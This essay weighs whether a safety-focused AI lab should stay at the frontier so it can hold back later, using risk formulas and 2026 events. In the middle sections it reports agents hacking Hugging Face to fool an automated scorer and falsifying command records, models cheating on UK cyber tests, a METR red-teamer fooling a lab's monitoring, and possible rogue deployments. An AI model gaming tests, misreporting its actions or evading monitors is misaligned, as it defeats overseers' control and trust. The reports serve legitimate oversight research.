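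Anthropic has given up revenue, government contracts and customers, but the commitments it dropped or narrowed were mostly ones that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model. Its record is therefore fairly good evidence that it would refuse a profitable contract, but much weaker evidence that it would let a competitor take the lead. The red-teaming goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* fits this pattern, since the company could reach it early without slowing down.

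### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Huamani (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

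He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on. He gave up money to offer this testimony about the incentive to defer, but it is not evidence that the company broke a specific rule.

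Two senior safety researchers who stayed publicly agreed with parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

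Coxon reached a much larger audience by resigning than he could have from inside the company. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. On 12 September, Amodei published his proposal to pace the frontier. It is hard to know how much the resignation contributed, because he may well have been writing the proposal already and the Hugging Face attack had put pressure on the whole industry. Hubinger and Marks also voiced dissent, but without leaving, which suggests that Anthropic's employees are freer to dissent than Johnson's officials were, though it is unclear whether their dissent changes what the company trains.

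### The reasons people give for staying

Amodei has responded to doubts about whether Anthropic would ever stop by saying that it believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is very demanding, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible while thinking that nobody knows how to build it yet, which is roughly what Hubinger described. By Amodei's wording, that would be no reason to stop. He also hasn't said what evidence would change his mind or who besides Anthropic would judge it. In July 2025 he said he saw absolutely no evidence that humans would be unable to control the technology.

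Nate Soares, a longtime critic of AI companies, thinks Anthropic's leaders already fail to act on what they say they believe. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because they expect to do it more safely than others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that forced this choice on them. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone. By this standard, Anthropic should be speaking out as forcefully as it can now, since it can speak plainly without giving up its lead.

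The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He argues that a frontier company can do valuable things that others can't, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He thinks working there could be right even if the company did net harm, as long as his own work did good.

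Carlsmith also took steps to make sure he could leave Anthropic. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his work there, and said he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see his shares fall. If many employees did the same, Anthropic's leaders would have to take their objections more seriously. He also worries about so many safety-minded people working at one company, where they may come to think alike.

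Karnofsky's case for working at Anthropic depends less than the option-value argument does on the company having the courage to hold back later. He stresses benefits it can provide all along, such as developing cheap safeguards and spreading them to rivals. If large enough, these could justify the company's existence even if it never paused. That is a fair reply, but it rests on present benefits rather than option value, so it is no reason to count the power to hold back as a further benefit.

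### Making a promise to stop more credible

The company would be less likely to miss the moment or keep deferring action if it published a trigger that outsiders could observe and specified what would follow. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is weak on both counts. The company decides when it has met the threshold, has changed the definition twice, and doesn't have to pause when the threshold is crossed. A stronger rule would set a date or measurement in advance, at which development would stop unless the trustees or an outside body approved continuing. This would shift the burden of proof to the people who wanted to continue.

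Any such rule should be hard to rewrite at the last minute. Anthropic's board can change the company's scaling policy after consulting the Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. If changes took effect only after six months, the company could still learn from experience, but it couldn't relax a standard as soon as it became inconvenient.

Outside verification makes a trigger harder to ignore. Under the July policy, Anthropic must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It must also seek an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Embedded evaluators can add independent evidence. These employees, reviewers and evaluators can't stop a training run, but they can make it embarrassing for the company to deny that a trigger has been reached. Verification also reassures other labs that a pause is real,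 which makes them more likely to join it.

Binding law is the strongest safeguard, because it removes the need for a company to act against its own interest and holds its rivals to the same rule. A lab that doubts it would hold back later should want legislators to bind it now, while the sacrifice still looks distant. The legislation a lab asks for is therefore evidence of whether it would hold back. Anthropic's leaked October bill was evidence that it would not, since the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophe before it could block a model. Amodei's November principles are considerably better. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. Congress has not passed such a law, so the people who would lose most by stopping still decide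 whether to stop.

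## Whether the same influence is available without leading

People who have never built a frontier model contributed to several of the successes described so far. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, British government testers checked Mythos Preview, and safety advocates got Anthropic to promise changes to its leaked bill. If people like these can supply most of the influence expected from a leading lab, there is less reason to accept the risk that such a lab adds.

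### Comparing a lab with the next-best route

Zeckhauser's town had good reason to rent a fire engine until somebody thought of an insurance pool. The value of keeping a lab at the frontier likewise depends on the alternatives. Suppose a leading lab's influence prevents 10 units of harm and its presence adds 6, for a net benefit that seems to be 4. Outside evaluators and government testers prevent 5 units and add almost none. Because some of their work overlaps with the lab's, together they prevent only 11. The lab therefore prevents 6 units that the outsiders would not, and the 6 units it adds cancel that gain.

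The result changes if the outsiders need the lab. If they could prevent only 2 units without a leading lab that gives them access, the lab raises the total from 2 to 11, a net benefit of 3 after subtracting the harm it adds. An assessment of each alternative therefore has to estimate both how much of the lab's work it duplicates and how much it relies on the lab.

| Route | Safety demonstrations | Voice in government | Slowing down or holding back | Depends on |
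|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | Yes, but late for the newest dangers | Yes | Its own models only | Enough customers, staff and capital |
| Independent evaluators | Mainly of danger | As a source of evidence | No | Access and computing power |
| Government testers | Mainly of danger | Direct | Only with legal powers | Access and political support |
| Outside research groups | Of danger and of safety methods | As a source of evidence | No | Models they can study |
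| Concerned staff at other labs | Cheap safeguards | Through letters and testimony | By persuading managers | Their employer's tolerance |
| Public campaigns | No | Through voters and legislators | Only through law | Public attention |

### Staying slightly behind

A close follower keeps its models a few months behind the best, as some of Anthropic's early supporters thought the company had agreed to do. It can still test safeguards and brief officials, but it can't slow progress at the frontier by pausing alone, because other labs are already ahead.

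A safety-focused lab that is behind can still lengthen another lab's lead by promising not to overtake it. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of a safety-focused follower and six months ahead of the next company. The leader can pause for only two months before losing first place if the follower keeps going, but for six if the follower credibly promises to wait as well. This helps only if the leader wants to pause, and a careless leader would accept the extra security without pausing.

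One critic of Anthropic suspects that a model 25 per cent worse would be almost as profitable, and suggests that a lagging lab could compete by making its products more pleasant to use. The critic thinks that if Anthropic couldn't survive without pushing the frontier, its closure would probably be a good thing. The 25 per cent figure is a guess, and it is unclear what the model would be worse at. The guess has some support, since the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived.

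But profit can fall much faster than sales. A lab with revenue of 100 and fixed costs of 80 loses half its profit if sales drop by a tenth. The critic's guess holds only if customers hardly notice the difference or the follower saves a lot by copying methods other companies paid to discover.

A follower also has competitors behind it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A lab that deliberately stayed six months behind might be selling a model similar to ones its customers could download. It would probably have to stay within about three months of the leader, and even that would get harder. If the field moves twice as fast, a three-month lag means missing as much progress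 as a six-month lag used to, and the lab's older models help it less with research.

Customers, researchers and investors may all favor the leading labs. OpenAI's revenue growth recovered within weeks of a stronger release. Researchers who want to work with the newest models can go to another lab, and investors may be reluctant to fund a company that has promised not to lead.

The record of labs that have been behind suggests that trailing hurts a lab's influence less than its finances. Anthropic introduced responsible scaling policies, the safety practice that has spread furthest, when its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Google ranked seventh in early September 2026, but Hassabis's support for Amodei's pacing essay still made news that month, and Google signed the White House accord.

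Neither case shows that a permanent follower could survive. Anthropic's investors in 2023 may well have expected it to reach the front, and Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses. A safety-focused lab without income from other businesses would have less time to recover from falling behind, and might not be able to choose how far behind it fell.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators are strongest at demonstrating danger, because they don't sell the models they describe. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks and a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In early 2026 METR moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. It concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of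 agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have flagged the behavior almost immediately. That is reassuring for now, because current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so monitors have similar notes to read.

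METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what outsiders can add. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did.

METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that they could already work out the test answers. This corrected the public account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which had reported, based on OpenAI's disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsifications METR found were small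 experiments, but anyone who relies on such records to supervise AI has reason to worry.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered this tampering only on its second-to-last day. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, in which the team would have missed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outsiders' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

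OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure, and it could redact any non-public information. The records were so long that the team had to rely on AI to read most of them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of free usage for this work. METR also admits it was aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

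A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the law to require access after sufficiently serious incidents, as it does for American transport accidents. METR's earlier company-wide assessment had a similar weakness, since METR let every participant withdraw at any time without the public finding out and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central.

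Money is another constraint. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that fast-rising computing costs and the pace of development are straining outside testers just as models become harder to measure. A frontier lab doesn't have the same shortage of money, but it has its own products to defend. Anthropic itself gives a reason a lab can't replace outside evaluators. The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, so it needs people the public trusts to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

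### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute can show that a model is dangerous much as METR can, and it reports from inside a government.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on UK tests, published in July 2026, of whether models cheat on cybersecurity tasks by taking forbidden shortcuts. All five models did. Over 475 runs each, OpenAI's models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent and its Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. An outsider can make this kind of comparison far more credibly than either company could. It suggests that Anthropic's models behaved somewhat better, though chance could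 explain the smaller gaps and even the lower rates of cheating are a problem.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest test to date, which is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, which they could do only with OpenAI's cooperation.

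Politics can interrupt that cooperation. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. In October the administration reversed its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Having a safety-focused lab in the lead did not protect the cooperation, because Anthropic appears to have complied.

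Testing can also cause harm. In August the institute disclosed that its own agents, which had internet access for a cyber evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, and resumed most of its work around 1 October. A body with no competitors can pause its work more easily than a company can.

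The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will contribute to voluntary standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements, so it does not aim to make companies pause.

### Research groups outside the labs

A research group can develop safety methods as well as find faults. Apollo Research had worked on OpenAI's models before its embedded pilot began. It tested training methods that OpenAI had designed to stop models from scheming, and showed that models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. It also found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly follow their predictions of what a grader would reward instead of what users had asked for. Labs could use such findings from an outside group that does not train frontier models.

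Groups that labs turn away can still study downloadable models without permission. If those models are only four to seven months behind the leading ones, researchers can examine the inner workings of systems that would have been near the frontier half a year ago. That weakens the claim that safety research needs a safety-focused lab in the lead. However, the institute measured the gap only on cybersecurity, and researchers can learn little from a downloaded model about how a company trains and uses its unreleased ones.

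That last limit is serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company long before its release.

### Concerned staff at other labs

Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that mostly ignores the risk. Researchers discussing this scenario imagine ten such people in a company of about a thousand. The ten could gather evidence of danger, study alignment, and introduce safeguards that need few resources and inconvenience nobody. One side expected them to get about 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A sceptic put it nearer 0.3 per cent and thought almost every useful safeguard would disrupt someone else's work. The company might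 also stop the team from publishing.

An additional cautious employee may still do more good there than at Anthropic, which already has many. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, urges researchers to quit over safety and found a more careful lab that will win the race, which is roughly what Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The new lab would have a voluntary safety policy that it could escape if the race became too competitive. The joke makes a fair point about careful people who leave one lab to start another, since each new lab adds a competitor. It applies less to people who leave to become evaluators or government testers.

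Staff can also act together across companies. In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their employers over risk, six of them anonymously, as The Hill reported. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

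In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately limit the speed of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare for a later slowdown, not to slow down now. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employers' involvement makes such a letter easier for employees to sign, but it probably also makes the letter milder.

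The letter made it harder to dismiss pacing as an idea of people who don't understand AI, and within seven weeks the heads of several leading companies had endorsed it. The Hugging Face attack also increased support for pacing, so nobody can say how much the letter achieved alone. The letter's authority came from signatories who work at frontier companies, many of them outside Anthropic. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its staff would presumably have signed as employees of OpenAI or Google.

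An earlier letter shows that a company may have to concede little to its employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signatories urged limits on military AI during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They wanted to prevent officials from playing the companies off against each other. OpenAI later signed a contract with the Pentagon.

### Public campaigns

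Campaigners can't run a safety test or withhold a model, but they can affect what legislators think voters want. They also have no product that a slowdown would hurt. Axios observes that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the campaign to slow AI before founders and chief scientists took it up. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause more than three years before *Pacing the Frontier*, but the companies did not pause.

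Coxon's resignation got far more attention than most campaigns. US lawmakers called for new AI rules after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, according to a headline carried with The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), but Congress had not passed any by December. Campaigns seem to depend on accidents and insiders to make their case urgent, though the insiders were repeating arguments that outsiders had been making for years.

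### Access and the power to withhold

Defenders of a leading safety-focused lab can reply that most of these alternatives depend on developers' permission. METR, Apollo Research and the British testers see only what companies let them see. If every frontier developer were hostile to outside testing, outsiders would be left with public products and downloadable models. Anthropic may therefore deserve some credit for the evaluators' record, since its September commitment led OpenAI, within hours, to promise similar access.

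This reply is partly right. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to unreleased models months before that commitment, so Anthropic is not the only developer willing to give evaluators access. It is also unclear whether the lab setting the example must be in first place, since Anthropic's scaling policy spread when Anthropic was behind. A law that guaranteed access would remove the need for an example.

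Events in 2026 also qualify the other half of the reply, that only a developer can withhold its own model. A government can evidently keep a finished model from customers, whatever the developer wants. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs.

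Those restrictions governed who could use a model outside the company. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and OpenAI deactivated it afterwards. Officials can't suspend a model they have never heard of, and METR's investigators had no authority to switch one off. In December 2026, the company that had trained a new model still decided whether to stop it from helping to build its successor. None of the alternatives provides that power. However, Anthropic has it only over its own models, and using it alone delays the frontier by no more than Anthropic's lead.

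## Estimating the option's value against present costs

Staying at the frontier to keep the power to withhold a model is justified only if the lab can expect to lower catastrophic risk by more than its presence adds in the meantime. Both effects can be expressed in percentage points of catastrophic risk. A lab that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 25 to 20 per cent provides a benefit of 5 points, while one whose presence raises the chance from 20 to 20.1 per cent adds 0.1 points of risk.

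The starting level of risk is a matter of judgement. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports Amodei's own estimate, and a 5-point reduction from 25% would remove a fifth of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

Measuring costs in points of risk leaves out what people gain from having advanced AI sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts those gains for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. By that reckoning, some of the speedup a frontier lab causes is a benefit. But in the paper's forum version, Bostrom adds that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk,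 which is the one that matters for a lab whose stated purpose is to reduce that risk.

### Multiplying the conditions

Holding back reduces risk only if a critical moment comes, the lab is at the frontier at that time, it recognises the moment, it acts, and its action succeeds. The expected benefit is the product of these five chances and the risk reduction that success would bring. Subtracting the holding cost gives the option's net value:

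V = P(moment) × P(frontier) × P(recognise) × P(act) × P(succeed) × D − c × T

Here D is the reduction in points, c is the yearly holding cost in points and T is the number of years. Each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met, so P(act) is the chance that a lab acts, given that it is at the frontier and has recognised the moment.

The values below are illustrative. The last column gives the value at which the option would break even, with all other values unchanged.

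| Quantity | Illustrative value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| A critical moment comes | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| The lab is at the frontier | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| It recognises the moment | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| It acts | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Its action succeeds | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Risk reduction if it succeeds | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| Yearly holding cost | 0.1 points | 0.07 points |
| Years held | 3 | 2.1 |

The five chances in the table multiply to 0.042, so the lab has only about a one in 24 chance of doing what it stayed at the frontier to do, even though no single chance is very low. That makes the expected benefit 0.21 points. Subtracting 0.30 points for three years of holding the option leaves a net value of −0.09.

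Raising the chance of acting from 0.5 to about 0.71 would be enough to break even. Better recognition would help less, because the lab would have to be certain of spotting the moment to break even that way. The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If all five chances are 0.1 higher, the expected benefit is 0.50 points, and if they are all 0.1 lower, it is 0.07. Someone who admires a lab will probably overestimate several of these chances at once.

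*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a similar criticism of plans for aligning AI. It lists eight conditions that must all hold for one plan to work. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. The essay argues for plans that can succeed in several ways.

A frontier lab can also reduce risk by spreading safeguards and informing governments. Benefits that arrive every year can be subtracted from the holding cost. In the example, safeguards worth 0.03 points a year would be enough to break even, with no change in the lab's willingness to hold back. This is roughly a numerical version of Karnofsky's case for Anthropic. The same safeguards can't also count towards D, because the estimate would then include them twice.

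### Comparing with a world without the lab

Every quantity in the formula should be a difference between the world with the lab and the world without it. If another developer would have held back at the same moment, or a government would have forced it to, the lab gets no credit for that part of the reduction. In the example, once a critical moment comes, the lab has an 8.4 per cent chance of delivering the 5-point reduction. If someone else would have delivered it 2 per cent of the time without the lab, the lab's contribution is 6.4 percentage points, and the expected benefit falls from 0.21 to 0.16 points.

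The adjustment would be large for the December cryptography warning, which OpenAI could have given on its own, and probably smaller for the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

The lab's costs also depend on what would have happened without it. If a lab speeds up the field by a week, but its researchers and chips would have sped it up just as much at a rival, the lab hasn't added a week's worth of risk.

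### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Suppose a safety-focused lab is equally likely to turn out driven or restrained. A driven lab has a 0.9 chance of being at the frontier but only a 0.2 chance of acting. A restrained lab has a 0.3 chance of being at the frontier and a 0.8 chance of acting.

| Type of lab | At the frontier | Would act | Both |
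|---|---|---|---|
| Driven | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Restrained | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The averages are the same as in the original estimate, and multiplying them gives 0.30, but the true probability that the lab is at the frontier and acts is 0.21. Using this lower probability reduces the expected benefit from 0.21 to about 0.15 points and the net value from −0.09 to −0.15.

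The formula should not use 0.5, because that is the chance that a lab picked at random would act, and the formula needs the chance for a lab that has reached the frontier. Three-quarters of the labs at the frontier are of the driven type, so the right figure is 0.35. Anyone who sees a safety-focused lab in first place should therefore become somewhat less confident that it would stop.

There is some evidence for a correlation in the other direction. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which unsafe development was faster, and found that those who were behind chose it more often. A lab in front may be able to show more restraint than one that is struggling to keep up. If a lab would act 60 per cent of the time at the frontier and 35 per cent of the time behind it, the average is still 50 per cent, but the joint chance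 rises to 36 per cent. However, the players had no investors or staff, and they had not been selected for their drive to win.

Clear warnings can also raise several chances at once. Suppose half of critical moments are obvious and half are subtle. At an obvious one, the lab always recognises the danger, acts 80 per cent of the time and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. At a subtle one, the figures are 40, 20 and 20 per cent. The averages are still the original 70, 50 and 40 per cent, but the expected benefit rises to 0.37 points, which turns the loss into a gain of 0.07 points.

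That gain may be illusory, because an obvious danger would also alarm rivals and governments. If the lab contributes 3 points at an obvious moment and 7 at a subtle one, the average is still 5, but the expected benefit is only 0.23 points because the lab would succeed mostly in the cases where others needed it least. The option's net value is then negative again, at −0.07 points. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines a parallel question about alignment techniques, whose combined protection depends on whether they fail independently or together.

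Economic models disagree about whether a larger possible catastrophe makes a lab more likely to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every developer equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a developer compares waiting with deploying, so even an enormous danger doesn't restrain the race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of two profit-maximising firms. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and always racing is not. A firm in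 this model can lower the danger by slowing down, whereas a developer that expects someone else to cause the same catastrophe anyway gains nothing by waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could therefore raise the chance that a lab acts.

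### Costs now, benefits later

The lab adds risk from the first year, but it provides a benefit only if it is still a frontier developer at the critical moment. The simple formula ignores both when that moment comes and the chance that a catastrophe happens first.

The estimate can include both as survival probabilities. If each year the lab has an 84 per cent chance of keeping its place, which gives the original 0.6 after three years, and the world has a 97 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, then the option has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving any given year. The estimate subtracts 0.1 points at the start of each year in which the lab still has the option and leaves the other factors unchanged.

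| Critical moment comes after | Chance the option survives | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.10 | +0.19 |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.18 | +0.05 |
| 3 years | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| 6 years | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.28 |

The loss at three years is slightly smaller than before because a lab that drops out stops incurring the costs. On these assumptions, the option is worth holding if the critical moment is at most about two years away. So people who expect that moment soon have a better argument for keeping a lab at the frontier than people who expect it in the 2030s, even if they agree about everything else.

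Using an average date can also mislead. If the moment is equally likely to come after one year or after five, the average wait is three years, but the net value is −0.02, compared with −0.06 for a fixed three-year wait, because the early date adds more value than the late date removes. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) notes that expected utility theories generally favour an uncertain delay over a fixed one of the same average length, although people are often averse to uncertain timing.

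Economists usually allow for delay with a discount rate, which shrinks future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. A rate of 3 per cent would have nearly the same effect on the table as a 3 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. But a pure time preference means caring less about a death in 2029 than about one in 2026 because it comes later, and a lab that exists to prevent catastrophes seems to have little reason to do that. *The discount rate is not zero* draws the same distinction for future generations, discounting future lives for the chance that a catastrophe prevents them but not for their date.

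Discount rates taken from other work may already include some of the risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a single rate can reflect short-sightedness, fear of one's own death and fear of human extinction. Applying such a rate to benefits already multiplied by the chance of survival would count the risk of extinction twice.

A fixed rate also ignores the lab's ability to change the chance of survival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm weights its future profits by the chance that no disaster has happened yet, and discounts them separately for time. More danger makes firms more willing to hold back, while more impatience makes them less willing. Folding the danger into the discount rate would treat it as impatience, and so imply that more danger makes firms less willing to hold back.

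### What a few days are worth

The illustrative holding cost of 0.1 points a year sounds small, and a model by Gan gives a way to check it. He treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning a chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk. Capping the risk each company may take would lower this to about 40 per cent. Gan models the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard every month to produce that result.

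The same formula can estimate the value of a single month. The 75 per cent risk is higher than most estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. The table uses his figure for research productivity and changes only the level of risk.

| Risk at full speed | Reduction from a one-month delay at the start | Speedup that would add 0.30 points |
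|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 points | 3 days |
| 25% | 1.8 points | 5 days |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 11 days |

At a risk of 25 per cent, the example's total holding cost of 0.30 points is equivalent to speeding up the whole field by only five days over three years. A lab that speeds the field up by more than that has a higher holding cost than the example assumes. The 5-point benefit is equivalent to a delay of about three months, roughly the most that a lab with a typical lead could achieve by pausing alone.

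This allows a rough comparison in days. A 4.2 per cent chance of gaining three months is worth just under four days, so a lab with those chances should stay at the frontier only if it will bring the field forward by less than that while it waits. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous AI is, because more danger raises both the value of the delay and the harm from the speedup, and so barely changes the answer.

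The comparison treats all days as equally valuable, which understates the case for the lab if researchers can achieve more with time near the end. If a late day is worth two early ones, the lab could speed up the field by nearly eight days before the harm outweighed the benefit. Faster progress also shortens the time people spend exposed to each generation of models. In Gan's scenario this effect is small at the start, where waiting a year adds 0.018 to the total hazard through longer exposure, while the safety research done as a result cuts it by 0.89.

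If safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes, a speedup would do less harm, but a pause would be worth less too. Uncertainty about how much the lab speeds up everyone else matters more for the comparison, and the studies of Anthropic's own acceleration couldn't settle it.

### Published numbers

Few published figures exist for the value of holding back, and most are personal judgements. The most useful come from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It compares several plans, lettered much like Greenblatt's. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports Lifland's estimates for each plan and the range of odds that five of the scenario's authors gave for that plan happening.

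| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: racing at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland therefore thinks that a leading lab that holds back improves the odds by 15 points over a race, three times the figure in the worked example. He estimated the outcome of trying each plan, so his 15 points already account for attempts that fail, and the formula no longer needs a separate chance of success. Multiplying the 15 points by the product of the other four factors, 0.105, gives an expected benefit of about 1.6 points and a net value of +1.3.

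That result strongly supports the defenders of a frontier lab, but the comparison behind it may overstate the lab's value. By Lifland's estimates, the transition takes about 1.1 years under Plan C and about one year under Plan D, so a very large drop in risk comes with a delay of about five weeks. Some of that drop may come from other precautions that a lab willing to slow down would take. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than racing.

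His colleagues' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in a race range from 10 per cent for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, to 55 per cent for Greenblatt. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks current race conditions make progress too fast and AI systems' work too complex for people to keep control.

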